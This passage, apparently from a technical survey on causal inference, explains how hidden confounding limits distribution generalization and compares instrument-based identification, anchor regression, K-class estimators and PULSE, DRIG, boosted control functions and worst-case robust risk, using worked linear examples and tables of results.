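If the worst-case risk of g is no larger than that of f, this expression is at most s², so D_i ≤ 2s. The mean squared difference between f and g is then at most 4 Var(ξ) under every intervention. Proposition 3.2 follows because the mean squared difference between two different linear functions grows without bound when the covariates vary without limit in all directions.

Christiansen and colleagues relate the bound to the strength of the confounding, but Var(ξ) also includes noise in Y that is unrelated to H. The bound is loose in the confounded example, where it equals 8. The same steps give a tighter bound if s is replaced by the root mean square of E_i[ξ | X], the part of ξ that is predictable from the covariates. In the training distribution this part is X/2, with mean square 0.5, so the new bound is 2. The function with slope 2 reaches this bound, since its squared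 distance from f is 2 and it has the same risk as f. Without confounding, the tighter bound is zero, so no other function can match the causal function's risk.

### Two models with the same training data

Everything so far assumed that the analyst knows f, but data on X and Y alone do not determine f. With Gaussian noises, the training data of the confounded example also fit a model without a hidden confounder, in which Y is 1.5X plus independent noise of variance 1.5. If interventions can replace X with any independent variable whose second moment is at most 10, the worst-case risk of slope b is 10(1 − b)² + 2 in the confounded model and 10(1.5 − b)² + 1.5 in the unconfounded one. The minimax slope is therefore 1 in the confounded model and 1.5 in the unconfounded one.

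| Slope used | Excess over the minimax risk, confounded model | Excess over the minimax risk, unconfounded model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

No slope has an excess below 0.625 in both models, so distribution generalization is impossible here. The ambiguity extends far beyond these two models. If the hidden variable may account for nearly all the variation in X, then for every causal slope there is a Gaussian model that fits the training data.

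Non-Gaussian noise, which identifies f in some linear models, helps only partly in the confounded example. If H and e_X were non-Gaussian, the residual Y − 1.5X would no longer be independent of X, which would rule out the unconfounded model. But the data still would not distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 2. H and e_X are unobserved, so we can swap their names whatever the noise distributions, and the same equations then become Y = 2X − H + e_Y.

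### How an instrument identifies the causal function

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is an observed variable Z that provides the missing information. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists three conditions, which it takes from Newey and Powell (2003):

- Z is independent of the hidden confounder.
- The distribution of the covariates depends on Z.
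- Z affects the outcome only through the covariates.

For example, suppose a coin toss decided during training whether to raise a person's X by 1. The coin toss is the instrument. If the causal slope is 1, raising X by 1 increases the average of Y by 1. The increase would be 1.5 in the unconfounded model and 2 in the model with slope 2. The analyst can therefore find the causal slope by dividing the difference in average Y between the two groups by the difference in average X. The confounding within each group does not matter, because the coin toss gives H the same distribution in both.

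With several covariates and a linear causal function βᵀX, the same idea gives the equations

E[Z(Y − βᵀX)] = 0,

where Z has mean zero. They determine β if and only if the matrix E[ZXᵀ] has rank d, the number of covariates. This is the rank condition. It requires at least d instruments, and these must move the averages of the covariates in d different directions. A nonlinear f with p unknown coefficients needs p independent equations of this kind, so a yes-or-no instrument cannot identify a curve with more than two coefficients from averages alone.

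An instrument contains more information than these averages, however. Saengkyongam and colleagues require the whole residual Y − g(X) to be independent of Z. In one of their examples, X = ZH + e_X and Y = X + H + e_Y, with all variables standard Gaussian. Z does not change the average of X, so every slope satisfies the equations above. But for Z = z, the variance of Y − bX is

(1 + (1 − b)z)² + (1 − b)² + 1,

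which is the same for all z only if b = 1. Independence thus identifies the causal slope where averages cannot.

A change in variance between training environments can be enough to identify the causal slope. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) looks for coefficients for which the average product of the residual and each covariate is the same in every environment. Suppose the variance of e_X in the confounded example is 1 in one environment and 3 in another. The average product of X and Y − bX is then 3 − 2b in the first and 5 − 4b in the second. These are equal only at b = 1, the causal slope. The OLS slope is 1.5 in the first environment and 1.25 in the second. The method assumes that the environments differ only in the noise variances of the covariates. If the distribution of H also changed, the products could differ even for the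 causal slope.

Saengkyongam and colleagues also applied their estimator to a well-known question about schooling and wages, using survey data on 3,010 young men that the economist David Card had analysed in 1995. The outcome was the logarithm of the wage, and the instrument was whether a man grew up near a four-year college. Because nearness to a college may itself be related to wages, they adjusted for experience, race, region and other variables.

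| Method | Effect of one year of education | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares (the standard instrument method) | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
| Residuals independent of the instrument | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

The instrument estimates are about twice the OLS estimate, but the two-stage least squares interval is wide enough to include the OLS value. Requiring independence narrows the interval enough to exclude it. If the instrument is valid, this suggests hidden confounding. The OLS slope would then be suitable for predicting the wages of men who choose their schooling as these men did, but the larger causal slope would be needed for men whose schooling a lottery decides. The analyst still has to argue from background knowledge that growing up near a college affects wages only through education.

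### What an identified causal function makes possible

If the training data identify f and the interventions keep the covariates within their training range, Proposition 4.3 guarantees distribution generalization for two kinds of intervention class. The first kind contains at least one confounding-removing intervention, and the second contains only confounding-preserving interventions. Christiansen and colleagues call both kinds well-behaved.

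The proof for a class with a confounding-removing intervention uses two facts: the causal function is minimax in every model that fits the training data, and all these models have the same causal function on the training range.

For confounding-preserving interventions, f may not be minimax, but the analyst can use it to work out every test distribution. Subtracting f(X) from Y in each training record gives the value of ξ that occurred with those covariates. An intervention changes the covariates by a known formula and leaves ξ unchanged, so the analyst can construct the test data. In the confounded example with f(x) = x, a shift of s turns each training record (x, y) into (x + s, y + s). If the causal slope were 2, the record would become (x + s, y + 2s). The analyst can then search for the function with the smallest worst-case risk over all the test distributions.

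### When the confounder's influence changes

Proposition 4.2 shows why some restriction on the interventions is necessary. Christiansen and colleagues consider models of the form

H = σe_H, X = γA + e_X + H/σ, Y = βX + e_Y + H/σ,

where A is an observed instrument and σ is a positive number. The factor σ sets the unit in which H is measured, and it cancels in the equations for X and Y. The training distribution is therefore the same for every σ. If γ is not zero, the instrument identifies β.

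Now let an intervention set X to iH, for some positive number i. The unit of H suddenly matters, because the new X is iσe_H. With noises of variance 1, the risk of slope b is

((β − b)iσ + 1)² + 1,

and the best slope is β + 1/(iσ). The following values are for β = 1 and i = 1.

| σ | Best slope | Risk of slope 1.1 | Risk of slope 2 | Risk of the causal slope, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.98 | 1.81 | 2 |
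| 1 | 2 | 1.81 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 82 | 2 |

The best slope always has risk 1, but the training data contain no information about which slope it is. The causal slope always has risk 2, so it is not minimax in any of these models. But it is the only slope whose risk is bounded across all of them, because the risk of any other slope becomes arbitrarily large for large enough σ. An analyst who follows Kostin and colleagues in minimizing the largest risk over all models that fit the training data would therefore choose the causal slope.

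The failure depends on knowing the sign of i. If the class contains both X = H and X = −H, the larger of the two risks for slope b is (1 + |β − b|σ)² + 1. This is smallest at b = β for every σ, so the causal slope is minimax among linear predictors in every model, even though neither intervention removes the confounding. Being well-behaved is therefore sufficient for generalization but not necessary.

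### Sufficient conditions for generalization

Christiansen and colleagues also cover interventions on observed exogenous variables A, which influence the covariates through a function g, so that X = g(A) + h₂(H, e_X). Such an intervention doesn't change the term with H, so it preserves the confounding. But the analyst needs to know g to predict how far the covariates will move. Their sufficient conditions are as follows.

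| Intervention on | Covariates stay within the training range? | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| X, well-behaved class | Yes | f on the training range |
| X, well-behaved class | No | f on the training range and a rule that extends it |
| A | Yes | f on the training range, and g |
| A | No | f on the training range, a rule that extends it, and g |

Linear extrapolation is such a rule, while continuity of f alone is not.

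For interventions on A, identifying f can be more than the problem requires. Gnecco and colleagues give an example with two covariates and one instrument, where the rank condition fails:

X1 = Z + V1, X2 = Z + V2, Y = X1 + U,

where the best guess of U given V1 and V2 is V1. The causal function is X1, but 2X1 − X2 fits the training data equally well. Suppose V1 and V2 are independent with variance 1, and interventions may change Z without limit. A linear predictor then has a finite worst-case risk only if its two weights add up to 1, because Z must cancel in the error. Among these predictors, 1.5 X1 − 0.5 X2 has the smallest risk, and it is the same whichever of the two candidate causal functions is true. The difference X1 − X2 = V1 − V2 does not depend on Z, so it remains a reliable clue to U however far Z moves.

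## Shifts along directions that varied in training

The causal function protects against shifts of any size, which many problems don't require. In linear models with hidden confounding, an analyst who can bound the size of future shifts can calculate a predictor with a smaller worst-case risk than the causal function. Training data determine that predictor as long as future shifts move the covariates only in directions in which they moved during training.

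### The best coefficients for a given bound

Kostin and colleagues work with a linear model of the form

X = V + S, Y = βᵀX + ξ.

Here β is the vector of causal coefficients, ξ is the outcome noise, and V is the covariate noise, which includes the influence of any hidden confounder. V and ξ have mean zero and may be correlated. The shift S is independent of both, is zero in a reference distribution, and varies across environments.

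The intervention class contains every shift whose second-moment matrix E[SSᵀ] is at most M, meaning that M − E[SSᵀ] has no negative eigenvalue. With one covariate, M is a number m, and the mean square of the shift is at most m. A fixed shift of size √m and a random shift with mean zero and variance m both have mean square exactly m.

Let b be the coefficients of a linear predictor and let d = b − β. The prediction error is ξ − dᵀ(V + S). Because S is independent of V and ξ, the risk is

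dᵀ(Σ + E[SSᵀ])d − 2dᵀc + Var(ξ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of V, and c = E[Vξ] is its covariance with the outcome noise. The shift affects only the first term, so the hardest shift in the class is one with E[SSᵀ] = M. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives (M + Σ)d = c. The minimax coefficients are therefore

b = β + (M + Σ)⁻¹c,

and their worst-case risk is Var(ξ) − cᵀ(M + Σ)⁻¹c.

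At M = 0, this is the OLS fit for the reference distribution. As M grows in every direction, the second term shrinks to zero, leaving the causal coefficients. The causal function has risk Var(ξ) under every shift, so the formula also gives the worst-case optimal predictor's exact advantage over the causal function.

In the confounded example, Σ = 2 and c = 1, so the formula gives the slope 1 + 1/(2 + m), which has worst-case risk 2 − 1/(2 + m). This is the same slope found earlier for a shift of known variance. The next table compares it with three fixed slopes.

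| Bound m | Minimax slope | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of OLS (1.5) | Worst-case risk of slope 1.25 | Worst-case risk of the causal slope (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.625 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.125 | 2 |
| 18 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 6 | 2.75 | 2 |

When m = 2, the shift can double the variance of X. OLS and the causal slope then have the same worst-case risk, and the minimax slope has a lower one. By m = 8, the gap in worst-case risk between the minimax slope and the causal slope has fallen to 0.1.

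With several covariates, the direction of the shifts matters as well as their size. In the chain example, let an intervention add a shift with mean square up to u to X2. The minimax predictor is then

(1 − 1/(2 + u)) X1 + (1/(2 + u)) X2,

which moves from OLS to the causal function as u grows. If the intervention shifts X1 instead, X2 moves by the same amount, because X1 affects Y and Y affects X2. The formula then gives 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 for every bound, so OLS remains minimax however large the shifts become. This agrees with the earlier finding that both covariates together form an invariant set when only the equation for X1 may change.

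### The price of a wrong bound

The slope of 1.25 is minimax for m = 2. But if shifts with a mean square of 18 can occur, its worst-case risk is 2.75, which is higher than that of the causal slope.

Christiansen and colleagues state the general rule in Proposition 3.4. Suppose an analyst chooses a minimax predictor for one class of interventions on the covariates, but the test distributions come from another class. The predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's if the true class is a subset of the assumed one, but it can be higher if the true class contains other interventions. The guarantee for subsets holds because the causal function has constant risk across these interventions. The minimax predictor does not exceed that risk anywhere in the assumed class, so it cannot exceed it in a subset.

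In the linear model, the minimax coefficients for a bound M do at least as well as the causal ones even if shifts exceed M, as long as the covariates' second-moment matrix is at most twice the planned M + Σ. For the slope of 1.25, the planned second moment is 4, so it does at least as well as the causal slope up to a second moment of 8, which corresponds to m = 6.

Underestimating the bound can do much more harm than overestimating it. An analyst who plans for m = 8 when no shift occurs uses a slope of 1.1 and has a risk of 1.82, compared with the best possible 1.5. Overestimating the bound never adds more risk than the gap between OLS and the causal function. The risk added by underestimating it grows without limit, so an analyst who is unsure about the bound should choose a generous one.

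### Anchor regression

Analysts can rarely specify M directly, but the training data may contain shifts of the kind they expect. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that learns the directions and relative sizes of the shifts from an anchor, an observed exogenous variable such as a location, a time period or an experimental batch. The analyst only has to decide how much stronger future shifts may be than those in training.

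The method splits the residual Y − bᵀX into the part that a linear regression on the anchor A can predict, written P_A(Y − bᵀX), and the remainder. It then minimizes

E[(remainder)²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − bᵀX))²].

At γ = 1 the two parts have equal weight and the solution is OLS on the training data. At γ = 0 the method uses none of the variation due to the anchor. As γ goes to infinity, the solution approaches the two-stage least squares solution, if that solution is unique.

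If the anchor is an environment label, the part of the residual that it predicts is the average in each environment. The analyst can then fit the predictor by centring the data, multiplying each environment's average by √γ, leaving the variation within environments unchanged, and running OLS.

The confounded example shows where the robustness comes from. Suppose that in training X = A + H + e_X, where a coin toss sets A to 1 or −1. The residual for slope b is

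(1 − b)A + (1 − b)(H + e_X) + H + e_Y,

and the anchor predicts only its first term. The objective is therefore

(2 + γ)(1 − b)² + 2(1 − b) + 2.

This is exactly the risk of slope b when a shift with mean square γ replaces A. The slope that minimizes the objective, 1 + 1/(2 + γ), therefore also minimizes the worst-case risk over all shifts with mean square up to γ. OLS on these training data has slope 1.33, which already minimizes the worst-case risk over shifts up to the size of those in training. For shifts with up to eight times that mean square, the optimal slope falls to 1.1.

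Anchor regression has the smallest worst-case risk of any linear predictor over shifts that act in the same directions as the anchor, are independent of the noise, and have a second-moment matrix at most γ times that of the training shifts. The anchor need not be a valid instrument, since it may also act directly on the outcome or on hidden variables.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also interpret γ in terms of quantiles, which may help in choosing it. The mean squared error depends on the anchor's value. If the data are Gaussian, the part of the residual that the anchor predicts is also Gaussian, and its square is below 3.84 times the mean square in 95% of draws. Anchor regression with γ = 3.84 therefore minimizes the 95th percentile of the mean squared error across anchor values. This assumes that future anchor values follow the training distribution, so an analyst who expects stronger shifts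 needs a larger γ.

Comparing anchor regression with OLS can also help check for confounding. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that if the two agree, the coefficients have a causal interpretation under suitable conditions. Agreement is not enough without those conditions. In the chain example, an anchor that acts only on X1 leaves the solution at 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 for every positive γ, even though X2 does not cause Y.

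### Why the training data identify the solution

The anchor regression objective contains only X, Y and A, all of which the analyst observes in training. Two models with the same training distribution therefore have the same objective and solution, even if their causal coefficients differ.

Kostin and colleagues show how this works for bounded shifts in general. Training data determine β only along the directions in which the covariates shifted, so the causal coefficients of two models that fit the data can differ only by a vector α orthogonal to every training shift. A test shift s changes the outcome by βᵀs in one model and by (β + α)ᵀs in the other. If s lies in the span of the training shifts, αᵀs = 0 and both models predict the same change.

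This cancellation occurs in the earlier example, where X1 = Z + V1, X2 = Z + V2, and the causal function could be either X1 or 2X1 − X2. If the mean square of Z is at most m, the quantities in the minimax formula differ between the two models, but the formula gives the same result for both.

| | Causal function X1 | Causal function 2X1 − X2 |
|---|---|---|
| β | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Covariance c of covariate noise and outcome noise | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
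| Minimax predictor, m = 0 | 2X1 | 2X1 |
| Minimax predictor, m = 1 | 1.67 X1 − 0.33 X2 | 1.67 X1 − 0.33 X2 |
| Limit for large m | 1.5 X1 − 0.5 X2 | 1.5 X1 − 0.5 X2 |

For shifts in Z, the analyst therefore does not need to know whether X2 affects Y.

In simulations by Kostin and colleagues, the error of OLS grew linearly with the permitted strength of shifts in the training directions, while the error of anchor regression levelled off. The formulas predict both results, since the minimax risk cannot exceed Var(ξ).

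### K-class estimators and PULSE

Anchor regression has the same algebraic form as K-class estimators, which the econometrician Henri Theil introduced in 1958 to estimate causal coefficients with instruments. A parameter κ moves the estimator from OLS, at κ = 0, to two-stage least squares, at κ = 1.

*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (Jakobsen and Peters, 2020) proved that a K-class estimator with a fixed κ below 1 converges to a minimax predictor over interventions that give the exogenous variables a second-moment matrix at most 1/(1 − κ) times that in training. The factor 1/(1 − κ) plays the role of γ, so κ = 0.75 corresponds to γ = 4. The result holds whether or not the data identify the causal coefficients. It also gives a reason to use a fixed κ below 1, which econometricians had questioned because the estimator then does not converge to the causal coefficients.

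Jakobsen and Peters also proposed a way to choose κ from the data when the aim is to estimate the causal coefficients. Their estimator, PULSE (p-uncorrelated least squares estimator), uses a statistical test of whether the residuals are uncorrelated with the exogenous variables. Among the coefficient vectors that the test does not reject, PULSE selects the one with the smallest training error. If the test rejects every vector, the method outputs a warning that the model may be wrong.

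PULSE is most useful with weak instruments, which hardly move the covariates. Two-stage least squares estimates can then vary widely from sample to sample. With so little information, the test rejects few candidate coefficients, so PULSE stays close to OLS, which is biased but often more stable. In simulations by Jakobsen and Peters, PULSE outperformed other estimators in several settings, including some with weak instruments. As the sample grows, the test rejects more candidates, and PULSE converges to the causal coefficients if the data identify them.

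PULSE is a poor substitute for choosing γ because the position of its estimate between OLS and the causal coefficients depends on how much data the analyst has, while the minimax position depends on how large future shifts may be.

### Changes in variance

When the anchor is an environment label, it affects anchor regression only through differences between the environments' averages of X and Y. In the earlier two-environment version of the confounded example, e_X has variance 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, but X and Y average zero in both. The anchor therefore predicts neither variable, and γ has no effect. If the environments are the same size, the solution is the pooled OLS slope of 1.33.

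Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, proposed a method that also uses changes in variance. They call it DRIG, for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. Write R_e(b) for the risk of coefficients b in environment e, and let environment 0 be the one with the smallest risk. DRIG minimizes

R₀(b) + γ Σ_e ω_e (R_e(b) − R₀(b)),

where the weights ω_e add up to 1. The method gives OLS on environment 0 at γ = 0 and OLS on the pooled data at γ = 1. Larger values of γ penalize coefficients whose risk rises in the other environments.

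In the example with two variances, the risk of slope b is 2(1 − b)² higher in the noisier environment. With equal weights, the DRIG objective is

(2 + γ)(1 − b)² + 2(1 − b) + 2,

which is the same as the anchor regression objective in the coin-toss example. The slope is again 1 + 1/(2 + γ), and a change in variance has given the same protection as a change in the average.

DRIG assumes a linear SCM whose coefficients are the same in every environment, while the distribution of the noise may change. It also requires a reference environment, where the second-moment matrix of the noise is no larger than in any other environment. An analyst can check this condition, because it is equivalent to the same condition on the second moments of X and Y. It fails, for example, if one of two environments has noisier covariates and the other has a noisier outcome. Shen and colleagues also give a weaker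 version that replaces the single reference with a group of environments with small interventions.

Under the reference assumption, the DRIG objective equals the worst-case risk over all noise distributions whose second-moment matrix is at most the reference matrix plus γ times the average excess over it in training. If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG and anchor regression are identical. If some variances also differ, DRIG protects against shifts in more directions than anchor regression does.

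The analyst chooses γ. Shen and colleagues suggest one extension that sets γ using data from the test distribution, and another that replaces this single number with a matrix, so that protection can be stronger in some directions than in others. They tested DRIG on single-cell gene activity and intensive-care data.

### Boosted control functions for nonlinear models

The formulas above rely on linear equations. Gnecco and colleagues allow a nonlinear causal function f while keeping a linear effect of the exogenous variable Z on the covariates:

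X = MZ + V, Y = f(X) + U.

In this model, M is a matrix of coefficients, and U may depend on V through hidden confounding. The analyst observes Z in training but not at test time.

The solution, the boosted control function, adds to f the best guess of U from the features of the covariates that Z cannot affect. In the example with two possible causal functions, the feature Z cannot affect is X1 − X2, and the best guess of U is (X1 − X2)/2. Adding this to X1 gives 1.5 X1 − 0.5 X2, which is also the limit of anchor regression for large γ.

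If Z can move the covariates in every direction, no such feature exists and the boosted control function is f. The boosted control function has no parameter like γ to adjust for the size of the shifts, so a predictor that relies more on the confounded covariates can have a lower worst-case risk if shifts are known to be small.

Gnecco and colleagues prove that the boosted control function is minimax for shifts in Z. They also give necessary and sufficient conditions for training data to identify it, which can hold when f itself remains unidentified. The approach has several requirements:

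- The effect of Z on the covariates must be linear, or linear in known transformations of Z.
- If Z is an environment label, the covariates must have the same distribution in every environment apart from a shift in their averages.
- Test distributions must not give positive probability to events that had probability zero in training, unless the function class determines how predictors extrapolate.

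Gnecco and colleagues developed an algorithm called ControlTwicing to estimate the boosted control function. It works with standard methods such as random forests and neural networks. They tested it on California house prices, with latitude and longitude as the exogenous variables. A model that uses the coordinates directly as covariates has to extrapolate when it predicts prices in an area that training did not cover. Their method avoids this problem by using the coordinates to learn how the other covariates vary across locations. The boosted control function outperformed standard prediction methods under new geographic shifts and had similar accuracy otherwise.

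### When training barely moves an unstable covariate

A direction may vary in training, but too little for the methods to learn much from it. Yang and colleagues studied such a case in a simulation published in October 2026. The training model is a variant of the chain example,

Y = 2X1 + e_Y, X2 = 0.5Y + e_2 + 0.3A,

where the anchor A takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. It accounts for only about 1.4% of the variance of X2.

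The equation for X2 changes in all three test distributions. The coefficient of Y becomes −0.5 in the first and −1 in the second. In the third, it rises to 1 and the noise triples. The equation for Y stays the same, so the causal predictor 2X1 has a risk of about 4.01 in all three.

Yang and colleagues compared anchor regression and DRIG with their own method, which penalizes violations of their criterion that squared error be equal at every predicted value. The penalty needs only one training distribution. It works as if the analyst had created synthetic environments by reweighting the training records according to their predictions. The averages below are from 100 simulated datasets.

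| Method | Worst-case mean squared error | Distance from the causal coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 13.85 | 0.856 |
| DRIG | 12.68 | 0.802 |
| Anchor regression | 6.56 | 0.370 |
| Synthetic environments, anchor ignored | 4.22 | 0.053 |
| Synthetic environments within each anchor value | 4.11 | 0.035 |
| Causal predictor | 4.01 | 0 |

With unlimited data, anchor regression would converge to the causal coefficients as γ goes to infinity, because the anchor shifts only X2. But OLS gives X2 a weight of about 0.6, and because the anchor is weak, lowering this weight to 0.05 would require a γ of about 600. In a finite sample, such a large γ also magnifies chance correlations between the anchor and the noise.

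The guarantee for anchor regression covers shifts that are independent of the noise. The test interventions change how X2 depends on Y, so for a finite γ they lie outside this class, and the result does not contradict the guarantee. The simulation measures how close each method comes to the causal function, not whether anchor regression is minimax for bounded shifts.

The anchor changes only the average of X2, so with A = 0 as the reference environment, anchor regression and DRIG have the same solution for a given γ in an infinite sample. The gap between them in the table must come from sampling error or from the values of γ that Yang and colleagues tried.

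For each method, Yang and colleagues chose the tuning parameter with the lowest average worst-case error on the test distributions themselves. This is called oracle tuning, because a real analyst would not have the test outcomes. Oracle tuning makes the poor results of anchor regression and DRIG more informative, since no other value on their grids would have done better. But it does not show that an analyst could achieve an error of 4.22 with the new method, because there is no known rule for choosing its penalty from training data. In a nonlinear simulation from the same paper, the estimate's distance from the causal function was 0.70 without the penalty, 0.41 at a moderate penalty, and 0.80 at the largest one.

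The new method also depends on the shape of the noise. Yang and colleagues deliberately used noise with two peaks. If all variables were jointly Gaussian, the OLS residual would be independent of the covariates, so the penalty for OLS would be zero and the method would return the OLS fit. This would happen in both the confounded and chain examples if their noise were Gaussian.

A test on real data suggests that the methods complement each other. Yang and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others in single human cells. The training data included untreated cells and up to ten environments in which an intervention had suppressed one of these ten genes. The 50 test environments came from interventions on other genes. The worst-case errors below are averages over 20 random draws of the training data, again with oracle tuning.

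| Method | 1 intervention environment | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled OLS | 1.113 | 1.033 | 0.939 | 0.821 |
| Anchor regression | 1.042 | 0.875 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| DRIG | 0.993 | 0.776 | 0.705 | 0.688 |
| Synthetic environments | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| DRIG with synthetic environments | 0.721 | 0.678 | 0.671 | 0.677 |

DRIG improved substantially as the number of environments grew and overtook the synthetic environments once it had five. It also beat anchor regression in every column, as one would expect if suppressing a gene changes variances as well as averages. The comparison with OLS is somewhat unfair, because Yang and colleagues selected the 50 test environments in which OLS, fitted to untreated cells, had the largest errors.

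## Shifts in directions that training never showed

Anchor regression and DRIG guard against shifts in directions in which the covariates already moved during training. A test shift can also be in a new direction. For example, a hospital might change one laboratory test during the training years and replace a different one later. Several models then fit the training data equally well but imply different effects of the later change, and each has its own minimax predictor. Kostin and colleagues worked out what an analyst can still guarantee in the linear model of the previous section.

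### What the training shifts leave open

In that model, Y = βᵀX + ξ and X = V + S, where the shift S is zero in a reference environment. A shift changes the average product of X and Y by E[SSᵀ]β, so the training data determine β only along the directions that the shifts span.

We write β_seen for the part of β that lies in this span and α for the remainder. A different α fits the data equally well if the covariance between V and ξ changes to compensate. Kostin and colleagues call two models observationally equivalent if they produce the same means and second moments of X and Y in every training environment. Other features of the distributions don't matter here, since the squared error of a linear predictor depends only on these moments.

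A case with two covariates shows the consequences. Let V1 and V2 be uncorrelated with variance 1, and let

Y = X1 + aX2 + ξ,

where E[V1ξ] = 0.5, E[V2ξ] = 0.5 − a and Var(ξ) = 1 − a + a². The training shifts move only X1. In the reference environment, E[X1Y] = 1.5, E[X2Y] = 0.5 and E[Y²] = 3, whatever a is, and the shifted environments don't separate the models either. So β_seen is (1, 0), and the covariance vector that goes with it (the one for a = 0) is (0.5, 0.5).

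The possible explanations differ in how strongly X2 affects Y. If a = 0, X2 does not affect Y, and the two are correlated only through a hidden common cause. If a = 0.5, the correlation comes entirely from the effect of X2 on Y. If a = 1, the effect is twice as strong, but confounding in the opposite direction cancels half of it. Suppose the analyst knows only that a lies between −1 and 1.

Now let test shifts add an amount with mean square up to g to X2. For a known a, the minimax formula of the previous section gives X2 the coefficient

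(ga + 0.5)/(1 + g).

With no shift, this equals the OLS value of 0.5 for every a. At g = 9, it is 0.05 if a = 0 and 0.95 if a = 1. The coefficient of X1 is 1.5 in both cases if X1 does not shift. Each of these predictors has a worst-case risk of 0.725 in its own model and 8.825 in the other.

Distribution generalization therefore fails. In model a, the worst-case risk of a coefficient b exceeds the minimax risk by (1 + g) times the squared distance between b and the minimax coefficient. At g = 9 the minimax coefficients range from −0.85 to 0.95, so even the midpoint, 0.05, has an excess risk of 8.1 in the two extreme models. Unlabelled test data would not help, because they show how far X2 moved but not how Y responded. A single training environment with a shift in X2 would determine a. Kostin and colleagues suggest using their framework to choose such experiments by finding the model that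 is hardest for the current predictor.

### The worst case over all models that fit

For a fixed predictor, each model that fits the training data gives a different worst-case risk over the permitted shifts. In the example at g = 9, the OLS predictor 1.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 has a risk of

0.5 + 9(a − 0.5)²,

which ranges from 0.5 to 20.75. Kostin and colleagues say that the risk is partially identified, since the data determine this range but not the true value within it. They call the top of the range the worst-case robust risk. It takes the largest risk over all shifts and over all models that the training data leave possible.

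Their Theorem 3.1 gives a formula for it. The theorem assumes that the bound on the test shifts splits into a part in seen directions and a part in unseen ones:

M = γM_seen + gRRᵀ.

The columns of R are unit vectors that are orthogonal to each other and to every training shift, so g is the permitted strength in each new direction. The theorem also requires a limit B on the length of β, because otherwise α could be arbitrarily long and the risk infinite. Since β_seen uses up part of this length, α can have length at most C = √(B² − ‖β_seen‖²). The worst-case robust risk of coefficients b is then

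g(C + ‖Rᵀb‖)² + γ(β_seen − b)ᵀM_seen(β_seen − b) + R₀(b).

- R₀(b) is the risk in the unshifted reference environment, which the analyst can estimate directly.
- The middle term is the added risk from shifts in seen directions. It involves only the part of β that the data identify, and it is the same penalty that anchor regression uses.
- The first term is the added risk from new directions. ‖Rᵀb‖ is the length of the predictor's coefficients in those directions. In the hardest model, the true coefficients have length C and point the opposite way, so the two lengths add up.

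In the example, C = 1 and the formula becomes

0.75 + b² − b + g(1 + |b|)²

for a predictor that gives X1 the coefficient 1.5 and X2 the coefficient b. For g below 0.5, the best choice is b = (1 − 2g)/(2(1 + g)). For larger g it is exactly 0, and the predictor stops using X2.

It stops completely because the hardest model depends on the sign of b, with a = −1 when b is positive and a = 1 when b is negative. Moving b away from zero in either direction therefore takes it further from the hardest model's value of a. For large g, this penalty outweighs the help that X2 gives in predicting the confounded part of Y.

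| Unseen shift g | Best coefficient of X2 | Its worst-case robust risk | Same for OLS (coefficient 0.5) | Same for ignoring X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.625 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 0 | 9.75 | 20.75 | 9.75 |

Even the best predictor's risk grows without limit as g increases. The analyst can't use the causal coefficients, as they could under shifts in directions seen in training, because the causal coefficient of X2 is unknown.

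The theorem also gives a general threshold above which the best predictor ignores the new directions:

g ≥ (κ + 1)‖RRᵀc_seen‖/C,

where c_seen is the identified covariance vector and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. In the example this gives 1, while the predictor already drops X2 at g = 0.5. The threshold is sufficient but not necessary, because the proof replaces the exact gradient of the risk with an upper bound.

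An analyst who minimized the largest excess risk would choose 0.05 at g = 9, the midpoint found earlier, and never drop X2 completely. The two criteria give similar predictors here, but the worst-case robust risk also includes error that no predictor could avoid under the true model.

### Anchor regression and OLS under new shifts

In the example, the training shifts moved only X1, so anchor regression changes only the coefficient of X1 and keeps the OLS coefficient of X2, 0.5, for every γ. The worst-case robust risk of both methods therefore rises by (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25 for each unit of g, compared with 1 for a predictor that ignores X2. If the test shifts move only X2, a large γ makes anchor regression worse than OLS by up to 0.25, because protection against shifts in X1 reduces accuracy and those shifts never happen.

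Correlated covariate noise can make the difference larger. If V1 and V2 have a correlation of 0.5, with β_seen and c_seen unchanged, OLS on the reference environment gives X2 a coefficient of 0.33. As γ grows, anchor regression relies less on X1 and more on X2 to predict the confounded part of Y. The coefficient of X2 rises towards 0.5, and the added risk per unit of g rises from 1.78 to 2.25. So protecting a predictor against the shifts seen in training can increase its risk under new ones.

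Kostin and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst-case robust risk of both anchor regression and OLS grows linearly in g, at a rate of (C + ‖Rᵀb‖)², where b is the method's coefficient vector. Above the threshold, the best achievable rate is C², which anchor regression reaches only if it happens to give the new directions no weight. Anchor regression is also close to optimal when g is very small. In the table, for example, OLS loses only about 0.02 at g = 0.1. DRIG behaves like anchor regression, with its own set of seen directions.

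### How much depends on the assumed bound

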